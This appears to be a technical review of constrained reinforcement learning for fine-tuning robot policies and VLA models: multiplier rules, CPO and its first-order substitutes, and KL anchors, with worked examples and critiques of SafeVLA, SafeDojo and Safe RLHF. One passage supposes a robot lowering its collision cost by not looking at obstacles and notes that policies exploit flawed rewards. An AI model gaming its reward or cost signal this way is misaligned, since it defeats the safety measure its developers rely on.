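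Another remedy is the dual restart, which resets λ to zero as soon as cost is below the budget. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that a noisy estimate can trigger the reset by mistake. For the robot with one costly episode in ten, about half of the updates would record no cost, and each would remove a penalty the policy still needs.

For a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ is zero when cost is under budget and the highest allowed value when it is over. A restart applies only the first part of this rule. Engineers call switching between these extremes bang-bang control. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the multiplier's objective so that its exact solution no longer jumps between the extremes, and find it with a quick numerical search. They report that all six of their settings met their average-cost budgets.

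### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the violation. Training maximizes

$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big]$$

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating shows that the policy update weights the cost gradient by

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big)$$

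After the policy update, the program sets λ to this same expression, evaluated at the new policy's cost. The weight on cost is then an accumulated part plus ρ times the current excess, which is PI control with both gains equal to ρ. At ρ = 0.035, the spring model would have about a fifteenth of the friction it needs for critical damping. Developers can add friction by using a larger ρ in the penalty and keeping a smaller step size for λ.

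During a policy update, a PI multiplier stays fixed, whereas the weight in a true augmented Lagrangian falls as the policy becomes safer. The falling weight helps only if the program can estimate the new policy's cost between gradient steps, but PPO normally measures cost once per iteration.

Stooke and colleagues argue that their rule gives the same damping as the squared penalty, but more simply. The penalty adds a second term that depends on the curvature of the cost and can reduce the damping. It also changes the policy's objective, while PID control changes only λ.

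The squared penalty is useful when a single multiplier is not enough. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built their augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) for constraints that must hold in every state. The network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each state $x$. A function $F(x)$ measures future violations from $x$, for example as a discounted count, and the constraint is $F(x) \le 0$ for every state where the robot may start.

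Training this network by gradient ascent on its weights, the obvious method, does not change the multipliers by the intended amounts. Suppose the network represents a spot beside a stove and a spot in the hallway by similar features, and only the stove is dangerous. An update that raises the stove's multiplier by 0.1 might raise the hallway's by 0.09. The network can also forget a hazard when the policy stops visiting it, because the training data no longer include it.

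ALaM first computes what each multiplier should be,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\,F(x)\big)$$

and then trains the network to match these targets by ordinary regression. The hallway's target stays at zero, so regression pulls its multiplier back down if the network can tell the two spots apart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. They combined ALaM with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and report better safety and return than earlier methods.

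ALaM's stricter constraint is appealing for household robots but also makes the method harder to apply. It permits no rule-breaking steps from any starting state, so it cannot accommodate a budget of 2.32 such steps per search. If the robot begins an episode already touching furniture, no policy can meet the constraint from that state, and the state's target rises by $\rho F(x)$ in every round. The network would also have to recognize danger from camera images, including hazards that appear only rarely in recent rollouts.

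### SafeVLA's comparison of multiplier rules

SafeVLA also reports policies trained with a PID multiplier and others trained with an augmented Lagrangian that uses one multiplier for the whole task. The table gives success rate and cumulative cost. The budgets follow the 20% rule, and those for pick-up and fetch are inferred.

| Multiplier rule | Search | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |
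| PID | 0.859 / 1.64 | 0.862 / 2.27 | 0.635 / 8.29 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.849 / 3.33 | 0.928 / 1.65 | 0.673 / 7.99 |
| Cost budget | 2.32 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

The plain rule is within budget on all three tasks. PID is within budget on search and fetch but about 60% over on pick-up, where it also has the lowest success rate. The augmented Lagrangian is 44% over on search and about 17% over on pick-up. Taken at face value, these results show that the simplest rule kept to the budgets best.

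The evidence for that ranking is weak because Zhang and colleagues report one result per rule and task, without the PID gains, the number of training seeds or error bars. Results can vary widely between runs of the same rule. When Spoor and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper using PID with a cost limit of 25, cost averaged 26.6 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.7.

The success rates are also close. The best and worst rules differ by about three successes across 200 houses on search and about six across 172 houses on fetch. PID's deficit on pick-up is larger, about 11 of 171 attempts, or roughly two standard errors if the test scenes were the only source of random variation. Differences between training runs would make this deficit less convincing.

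Zhang and colleagues report the plain rule's cost on fetch as 8.084 in their main results and 8.984 in a later table. This discrepancy is larger than the differences in cost among the three methods on that task. The higher figure would put the plain rule over the inferred budget and give it the highest cost of the three.

The comparison also doesn't test whether PID reduces violations during training, which is the main reason to use it. It covers only the final policies, and the published training curves show only the plain method on one task. The results do show that both alternatives can train a pretrained VLA without destroying its skills. Ranking the rules would require several seeds. If a search run takes the 400 GPU-hours that Tayal and Nambi used for their method, five seeds for each of the three rules would take 6,000 GPU-hours on that task alone.

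### A tuning order

The plain rule has two settings, λ's starting value and learning rate, and the OmniSafe tutorial warns that results are sensitive to both. PID adds gains and smoothing weights, and the order in which developers choose values for all these settings affects how many runs they need.

The cost measurement and the reward scale come first, because changing either one later changes the right gains. Developers can then run the plain update, without Adam, and read the time $T$ between two cost peaks from the log. In the spring model the critical gain follows directly from that period:

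$$K_P = \frac{K_I\,T}{\pi}$$

With $K_I = 0.035$ and $T = 47$, the formula gives 0.52. Real training usually has some friction already, so this value is probably somewhat high. A high value fits the advice of Sohrabi and colleagues, who recommend starting with a proportional gain large enough to have a clear effect, then trying several values of $K_I$ around one that worked for plain ascent.

If the cost overshoots only once, as in SafeVLA's search run, there is no oscillation period to measure. Developers can instead start with a small $K_P$, double it until λ begins to jump from one update to the next, and then go back to the previous $K_P$. Smoothing can remove some of this jitter, but its delay should be much shorter than the time the cost takes to rise and fall.

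The derivative gain should be tuned last, and only if cost still overshoots while it is climbing. Cost in SafeVLA's search run fell below the limit within about 1 million steps, so tuning runs of 2 million steps, 13% of the full length, should be enough to compare early overshoot. These short runs can't show how the multiplier behaves once the robot has become better at its task, so the chosen gains still need to be compared with the plain rule in full runs with several seeds.

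## Constrained policy optimization and its cheaper substitutes

The plain multiplier update and its PID version both carry past cost forward between rounds, so the penalty on harm can be out of date. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new multiplier at every update by solving a small problem that includes the cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues designed it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) to keep every policy close to that limit during training, as well as the final one.

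### One update, step by step

Ideally, each update would pick the highest-return policy among those that meet the budget and differ only slightly from the current one. Checking a candidate's cost directly would mean running it on the robot, so CPO uses estimates from the current policy's rollouts. For a small change $x$ in the network's parameters, it approximates reward and cost by straight lines and the change in behavior by a quadratic:

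$$\max_x\; g_R^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta + g_C^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top F x \le \delta$$

$g_R$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $\Delta$ is again the current cost excess. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much parameter changes alter the action probabilities, so $\tfrac12 x^\top F x$ approximates the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one. The limit $\delta$, 0.01 in the original experiments, sets the size of the trust region, the neighborhood in which CPO uses its estimates.

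1. The program runs the current policy and estimates $g_R$, $g_C$ and $\Delta$.
2. It solves $F y_R = g_R$ and $F y_C = g_C$. Because $F$ has a row and a column for every parameter, inverting it is impractical. The conjugate gradient method finds an approximate solution using only products of $F$ with a vector, which the program can compute without storing $F$.
3. It calculates three numbers: $q = g_R^\top y_R$, $r = g_R^\top y_C$ and $s = g_C^\top y_C$.
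4. It checks the step that ignores cost, $x = \sqrt{2\delta/q}\;y_R$. If the predicted cost stays within budget, this is the proposed step and $\lambda = 0$.
5. Otherwise the cost limit binds, and the solution has a closed form:

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - \Delta^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mu\Delta + r}{s}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,(y_R - \lambda\, y_C)$$

6. A line search shortens the proposed step until its estimated cost and KL divergence, recalculated on the recorded data without the straight-line and quadratic approximations, are within their limits.

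Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising either one increases the return equally, and raising the first also increases cost, so $g_R = (1, 1)$ and $g_C = (1, 0)$. If $F$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, the step length is at most 1.

| Cost minus budget | Step | λ | Predicted cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| +0.6 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.75 | 0 |
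| +1.2 | (−1, 0) | None | +0.2 |

When the policy is 0.6 over budget, λ is 1.75 in the same update. λ depends only on the current estimates, so no running total has to build up or come back down.

In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring cost down to the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers cost as far as the trust region allows and ignores reward:

$$x = -\sqrt{2\delta/s}\;\,y_C$$

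CPO takes a recovery step, which only reduces cost, whenever the excess cost is larger than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the most that one step is predicted to remove. The SafeVLA search run started 11.2 over budget, so CPO would probably begin there with a series of recovery steps, whereas Lagrangian PPO starts with almost all the weight on reward. A long recovery phase could damage a pretrained robot's skills, because the robot can also reduce cost by standing still, and the recovery step doesn't discourage that.

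Calculating λ from scratch at each update also removes the averaging that a running total provides. Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update, while SafeVLA used 4,096. For the robot with one very high-cost episode in ten, the standard deviation of the estimated cost is about 2.6 over seven episodes and about 0.5 over 200, which is how many 500-step episodes fit in 100,000 steps. With updates that large, however, a 15-million-step run would contain only 150 of them.

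### What the guarantee covers

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget. It assumes that the program solves the update exactly, with the true advantages and before the straight-line approximations:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in a state.

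With the paper's settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the last term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. At $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the bound would allow cost to exceed the budget by 56, while the tasks' budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. If each step costs at most 1, discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound adds no information once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.035.

SafeVLA's discount factor of 0.99 reduces the multiple to 1,400. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 when $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ would require a δ of about $5\times10^{-7}$, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the value used in the experiments. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the update with the full theoretical guarantee would take impractically small steps, and they offer CPO as an approximation.

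The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further. Conjugate gradient solves its equations only approximately, a neural network estimates the cost advantages, and the line search tests the new policy only on states the old policy visited. On the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to shorten the horizon of the cost advantage by setting the parameter κ to 0.5 instead of 1, because at 1 the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

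The guarantee also requires a starting policy from which one step can meet the budget. A pretrained policy far over budget may not satisfy this, so the guarantee would not apply until recovery steps had brought the policy close enough to the budget.

To leave a margin for CPO's approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues added a second network that predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within 5 to 20 steps, depending on the task. They constrained the real cost plus this probability. The margin almost completely made up for the errors, although CPO nearly met the limits without it.

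### Memory and computing time

*CSPO* criticizes trust-region methods for requiring a lot of computation. The policies in the 2017 experiments had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and a few thousand parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single vector with one 32-bit entry per parameter takes 28 GB.

Conjugate gradient holds about four such vectors: the current solution, the remaining error, the search direction and the latest product with $F$. Together they take 112 GB, more than an 80 GB training GPU can hold. A direct implementation would also keep the weights, both gradients and the first solution in memory during the second solve, for a total of about 224 GB. Adam needs 112 GB for the weights, one gradient and its two running averages. The objection that CPO does not scale is therefore fair for full fine-tuning, but developers who already spread training over several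 GPUs could still use it with about twice the memory Adam needs.

Low-rank adapters make the objection much weaker. With about 100 million trainable parameters, each vector shrinks to 0.4 GB, and the four vectors for conjugate gradient shrink to 1.6 GB. Tayal and Nambi have already used adapters for this kind of work, fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT with adapters on its language-model layers and training the action head in full.

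Computing time remains a problem, because every product with $F$ requires passes through the whole model, including its frozen layers. With ten conjugate gradient iterations for each of the two systems, an update needs 20 products, and each takes roughly as long as two gradient computations. The total is equivalent to about 40 passes over the data, compared with four for SafeVLA. Estimating $F$ from a tenth of the data would reduce this to about four, but the estimate would be noisier.

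The closed-form solution also assumes that $F$ is positive definite. With 4,096 samples from a policy that chooses among 20 actions, the estimated matrix has rank at most 77,824, far below the 100 million needed for full rank. Implementations usually add a small constant to its diagonal, which makes the equations solvable but changes the step.

### First-order substitutes

Several methods avoid $F$ by replacing part of the CPO update with ordinary gradient steps.

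**FOCOPS** (first order constrained optimization in policy space) replaces the linearised problem. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) describes it in two stages. First, the method ignores the network and solves for the best action probabilities in each state, which have the form

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat{A}^R - \lambda \hat{A}^C}{\tau}\Big)$$

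where τ controls how far the probabilities can move. Gradient steps then bring the network as close as possible to $\pi^*$.

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes with equal probability. The short route has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.6, and the long route has a reward advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −0.6. With $\tau = 1$, the target probability of the short route is 69% at $\lambda = 1$ and 40% at $\lambda = 2$.

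The formula assumes that the current policy meets the budget, but a pretrained robot policy may not. In practice, FOCOPS also fixes τ and adjusts λ by dual ascent, which brings back the lag that CPO removes.

**CUP** (constrained update projection, 2022) splits CPO's single constrained step into two. The first step improves reward within a limit on policy change. The second lowers cost while keeping the policy close to the improved one. PCPO, an earlier method related to CPO, also takes a reward step and then projects the policy back to the cost budget, but it uses second-order calculations. *CSPO* argues that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the cost limit and may not lead to the best policy within it.

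*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* describes **CRPO** as alternating between reward and constraint updates without a dual variable. Each round improves reward if the estimated cost is within the budget plus a tolerance, and otherwise reduces cost.

This is simple and takes little compute, but a robot that starts far over budget would train on cost alone until it met the budget, as in CPO's recovery phase. Because of noise, the robot with one costly episode in ten would get a reward update after about half of its batches and a cost update after most of the others, even though its true cost is exactly on budget. Tayal and Nambi's safety gate makes a similar switch, but for each observation instead of each round.

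**Penalized PPO**, or P3O, replaces the search for λ with a fixed coefficient $w$ that applies only to cost above the budget:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - w\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

In the cup example, an ordinary fixed penalty of 11 sent the robot along the long route every time and left the hit budget unused. With P3O, a coefficient of 11 gives the best result, the short route in a third of episodes, because the penalty applies only to hits over the budget. Any coefficient above 10, the optimal multiplier, gives the same solution. A coefficient below 10 still leads to the short route every time. Developers don't know this threshold in advance, and *CSPO* warns that the large coefficients P3O relies on can amplify errors in the gradient estimates.

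Another penalty method, IPO, uses a logarithmic barrier that becomes infinite at the cost limit. It needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, so if a robot's policy starts above it, developers must first train on cost alone.

The method that *CSPO* proposes is a first-order relative of CPO's recovery step. It keeps a Lagrange multiplier and, when cost is over budget, adds a term to it:

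$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, \Delta)}{\lVert g_C \rVert^2}$$

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The added term, multiplied by the cost gradient, equals α times the shortest parameter change that would bring predicted cost back to the budget. The correction is larger where cost responds less to the parameters. It takes one extra gradient computation per iteration. As *CSPO* acknowledges, this method also suffers from noisy cost gradients when violations are rare.

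### How CPO compared in experiments

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method in simulated tasks where robots ran in circles inside a boundary or collected apples while avoiding bombs. Both methods used the same trust-region updates, so the main difference was how they set the multiplier. CPO kept cost near the limit for most of training, while the primal-dual runs often overcorrected or undercorrected. In one run, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

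*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and reported the opposite ranking. CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends. Ray, Amodei and Achiam, who had been the lead author of the CPO paper, called the result surprising. Safety Gym places obstacles at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing one safe path.

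A newer comparison in *CSPO* is less one-sided. *CSPO* tested both methods in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. The table gives return and cost for seven tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
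| Hopper, speed limit | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| Car, press buttons | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |

CPO exceeded the limit on four tasks, by up to 8.3, and Lagrangian PPO on three, by at most 1.8. CPO was well within the limit on the ant and humanoid tasks, where it gave up only about 3% of the return. On the hopper, its return was much higher than Lagrangian PPO's, but it exceeded the limit. FOCOPS exceeded the limit on four tasks in this comparison, by 1.7 to 6.0. The proposed method met the limit on all nine tasks, but its developers chose α separately for the running and navigation tasks, and they had an interest in the outcome.

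None of these tests used a large pretrained model. Tayal and Nambi say they compared their method with few published baselines partly because neither CPO nor RCPO, an earlier Lagrangian method, had a published VLA version. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* includes CPO among its baselines for simulated racing, but those policies take a short list of measurements as input instead of camera images. The results above are therefore weak evidence about whether CPO would keep a VLA's skills intact through a recovery phase.

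### A trust region is not an anchor

CPO's trust region limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the one from the previous round. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an extension of CPO, defines its trust region the same way. Because the region is re-centered on the current policy at every update, it limits how much the robot's behavior can change per update but not how much it can change in total.

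For example, suppose a policy controls one joint with a normally distributed command of fixed spread. A KL limit of 0.01 lets the average command shift by about 0.14 standard deviations per update. After 100 such shifts in the same direction, the average is 14 standard deviations from its start, and the KL divergence from the pretrained policy is 100, or 10,000 times the per-update limit. PPO's clipping doesn't limit this total drift either, because its ratio is also relative to the latest policy. Preserving what the robot learned from demonstrations requires a separate limit or penalty on divergence from the frozen pretrained policy.

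## Keeping the policy close to its pretrained starting point

A KL anchor measures how far the robot's policy has moved from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalizes the distance. With a penalty of strength $\beta > 0$, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

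The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favors actions the pretrained policy rarely takes. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The per-step divergences add up over an episode.

### Forgotten skills and flawed rewards

Fine-tuning a network for a new task can erase skills it already had. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that a model gets worse in situations it does not visit early in fine-tuning, even if it handled them well before. Techniques for retaining old knowledge reduced this forgetting and, in one scenario of the video game NetHack, raised the best score by a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

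A robot that is learning to fetch objects may get worse at grasping them while it learns to find them. The pretrained robot in SafeVLA completed only 14% of its fetches, so early training consists mostly of searching. Updates that improve the search also change layers that control the gripper. An anchor that measures divergence from the pretrained policy only on new rollouts does little to protect grasping directly during this period, because the rollouts contain few grasps. Developers can fix this by also measuring the divergence on images from stored demonstrations.

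An anchor also limits how far a policy can exploit mistakes in the reward or cost. SafeVLA's blind-spot rule records a collision only if the robot saw the object recently and no longer has it in view. In principle, a robot could lower this cost by not looking at obstacles before it hits them. The pretrained robot learned where to look from expert examples, so dropping that habit would increase the divergence. Learned scores probably leave more room for exploitation, since a policy may find motions that the scoring network misjudges in its favor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, note that optimizing an imperfect reward alone often makes a language model worse by the standard the reward was meant to measure.

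The direction of the divergence suits safety training because it penalizes strange new behavior much more than dropping an old habit. Giving up a route that the pretrained policy took 80% of the time adds only $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats, whereas always taking a route that it chose once in 10,000 attempts adds 9.2 nats. Behavior cloning on the pretrained policy's own actions minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which becomes infinite if the robot completely stops taking a route.

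### What clipping leaves out

With a clip range of 0.1, PPO lets an action's probability rise by 10% per iteration without leaving the range. At that pace, an action's probability could rise from 1% to 80% in 46 iterations, and SafeVLA's search run had about 3,700 iterations. An anchor's pull depends on the total distance from the pretrained policy, so it grows as these small changes add up.

For a robot that chooses from 20 discrete actions, the program can calculate the divergence exactly at each step and add it to the loss. For a model that outputs action tokens, the program can instead subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, using the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Both methods require the reference policy's probabilities for the same observations.

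For a flow-matching model with noise added at each of its $N$ small steps, the two policies differ only in their velocity fields. The divergence between their sampling paths is the expected value of

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{\lVert v_\theta(x_n,n,o) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_n,n,o)\rVert^2}{2N^2\sigma^2}$$

Halving the noise $\sigma$ quadruples the penalty for the same difference in velocity, so a β that works at one noise level may be too strong at another.

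### The anchored optimum

Consider a single decision in which action $a$ brings reward $r(a)$ and cost $c(a)$. For a fixed λ, training maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \lambda c(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big]$$

while the probabilities have to sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $r(a) - \lambda c(a) - \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ has the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

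$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{Z_\lambda}\exp\Big(\frac{r(a)-\lambda c(a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The anchored optimum takes the pretrained robot's probabilities and raises or lowers each one according to the action's reward minus its priced cost. A large β keeps the adjustments small.

Putting this policy back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function, which training has to minimize:

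$$D(\lambda) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\Big(\frac{r(a)-\lambda c(a)}{\beta}\Big) + \lambda b$$

$$D'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)}{\beta}$$

The slope of $D$ is the budget minus the expected cost, so the plain multiplier update is gradient descent on $D$. The curvature measures how fast expected cost falls as λ rises. Huang and colleagues derived both results for language models, where the action is a complete reply and the variance is computed for each prompt and then averaged, so only cost differences between replies to the same prompt count. Likewise, if every action available to a robot in some situation has the same cost, λ can't change its behavior there.

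For a robot that makes a sequence of decisions, the same formula holds in each state, with $r$ replaced by long-run reward minus later anchor penalties and $c$ replaced by long-run cost. Training reaches this optimum only approximately, because each round takes just a few gradient steps.

### A worked example

Suppose the pretrained robot takes a risky route (reward 1, cost 1) with probability 0.8 and a safe route (reward 0.6, cost 0) otherwise, and the budget is 0.1. The formula gives the odds of the risky route as

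$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(\text{risky})}{\pi_\lambda(\text{safe})} = 4\,\exp\Big(\frac{0.4-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

Meeting the budget exactly requires odds of 1 to 9, so

$$\lambda^* = 0.4 + \beta\ln 36 \approx 0.4 + 3.58\,\beta$$

The table shows the effect of β if each round finds the exact anchored optimum and λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.035.

| β | Final λ | Rise in λ that cuts the risky route from 90% to 10% | Curvature at final λ | Updates until cost stays within 0.01 of budget |
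|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.404 | 0.004 | 90 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.9 | About 95 |
| 1 | 3.98 | 4.4 | 0.09 | About 840 |

As β approaches 0, the robot switches abruptly between the routes at λ = 0.4, as it did in the cup example. The update becomes unstable when the step size times the curvature exceeds 2, which happens here when β is below about 0.0016. With a stronger anchor, the robot changes routes gradually, and training can settle on a single policy that takes the risky route 10% of the time. This requires a higher λ, which takes longer to build up.

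With partial policy updates, cost can still overshoot, but the anchor adds the friction that the spring model lacked. It pulls the log-odds of the risky route back toward their pretrained value with a force proportional to β.

The final policy earns 0.64 whatever the value of β, because with two routes the budget alone determines how often the robot takes each one. With more routes, a strong anchor can reduce the return. Suppose there is also a better safe route worth 0.9, and the pretrained robot takes it in 1% of episodes and the ordinary safe route in 20%. Under the anchored optimum, the robot takes the better route only 7% as often as the ordinary one at β = 1 and about equally often at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it almost always chooses the better route over the ordinary one.

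### When an anchor makes the budget unreachable

Developers can impose a hard limit on divergence instead of a penalty. Cutting the risky route from 80% to 10% requires

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

Under any lower limit, no policy meets the budget, so λ rises without bound. With a limit of 0.5, for example, the robot can reduce its use of the risky route only to 34%. Cost stays 0.24 over budget, so λ rises by about 0.008 per update and reaches about 31 after 3,700 updates.

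A penalty avoids this problem as long as the pretrained robot sometimes takes the safe route, but the division by $1+\lambda$ can bring it back. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a language model to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness. At each token it computes $k = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{2}k$ from the reward and adds the same amount to the cost. Merging the two gives

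$$\frac{\big(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big) - \lambda\big(c+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

As λ grows, the anchor's weight stays at $\beta/2$ while the weight on reward shrinks, so the anchor's strength relative to reward, $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, increases. With this constant weight, the odds of the risky route in the example can never fall below $4e^{-2/\beta}$. At β = 1, the robot takes the risky route at least 35% of the time, however large λ becomes, and the policy cannot meet the budget for any β above about 0.56. At β = 0.1, the value in *Safe RLHF*, the floor is negligible and the final λ is 0.71.

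Subtracting the whole anchor penalty from the reward keeps the anchor's strength relative to the reward at β, but removes the minimum on its weight in the policy update. That weight then shrinks as λ rises, so the anchor restrains the policy least when the cost overshoots its limit.

### Starting from an unsafe robot

An anchor preserves the pretrained policy's dangerous behavior along with its useful behavior. In the example, $\beta\ln 36$ is the sum of $\beta\ln 4$, from the pretrained robot's four-to-one odds of taking the risky route, and $\beta\ln 9$, from the strict budget. Before SafeVLA fine-tuned it, the robot averaged 13.5 rule-breaking steps per search, so an anchor would have pulled it toward collisions throughout training.

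One remedy is to apply the anchor only where a detector finds no danger. Tayal and Nambi use a learned detector to decide where their cost penalty applies, and the same detector could switch the anchor on and off. But the policy would then have no anchor where training changes its behavior most. If the detector flagged the fork between the two routes, the abrupt flip at λ = 0.4 would return. If it flagged only the last moment before a collision, the anchor would still pull the robot toward the risky route at the fork.

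Reducing β during training lowers the λ needed to meet the budget, but λ has to come down with it. Suppose β drops from 1 to 0.1 after λ has settled at 3.98. The robot abandons the risky route almost completely, which puts cost 0.1 under budget, and λ can then fall by at most 0.0035 per update. Reaching the new required value of 0.76 takes more than 900 updates, about a quarter of SafeVLA's search run. For λ to keep up in this example, β would have to fall by no more than about 0.001 per update. β should also stay above zero, or the flipping returns.

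A policy that starts out safer can meet the safety budget with less change. If fine-tuning on safe demonstrations first cut the chance of taking the risky route to 20%, the final λ would be $0.4 + 0.81\beta$, and meeting the budget would require a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats from the starting policy. *SafeDojo* starts all its methods from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on collision-free demonstrations. That policy still touched the obstacle in about 36% of episodes across the 16 training tasks. Collision-free demonstrations contain few examples of a robot backing away after drifting too close to an obstacle.

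Developers can also replace the reference policy during training. *Safe RLHF* trained in three rounds, each using the previous round's result as its reference. The share of replies that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the moving reference alone, because the team also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful replies between rounds and tightened the cost limit after the first round.

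In the two-route example with a hard limit of 0.5 nats, a second round starting from the 34% policy needs only 0.16 nats to reach the budget. But distance from the original model can accumulate from round to round, as it does with CPO's trust region. With many short rounds, the anchor would no longer preserve what the robot learned from demonstrations.

### Anchors in published robot training

*SafeDojo* joins a multiplier and an anchor in one loss:

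$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}\big)\Big] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \hat{A} = \hat{A}^R - \lambda\hat{A}^C$$

After each group of attempts, λ changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average predicted cost and the budget. The loss is not divided by $1+\lambda$, so a fixed β would keep the same strength relative to the reward advantage as λ changed.

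In its experiments, however, *SafeDojo* switches the anchor off by setting β to 0 and relies on clipping to limit policy change. Its ablations remove the safety network, the task reward, the constrained update or the adaptive multiplier, and they vary λ's starting value. None varies β, so they provide no evidence on whether an anchor helps a VLA.

Training there lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, which probably limited drift more than clipping did. Even within a clip range of 0.2 at each update, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 38% in 20 updates.

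Zhang and colleagues also list nothing that keeps SafeVLA close to its pretrained policy. They say they drew on *Safe RLHF*, and their printed loss has the same form but leaves out the KL terms and the pretraining loss, a loss that kept training the language model on its original examples. Their list of settings has no KL coefficient.

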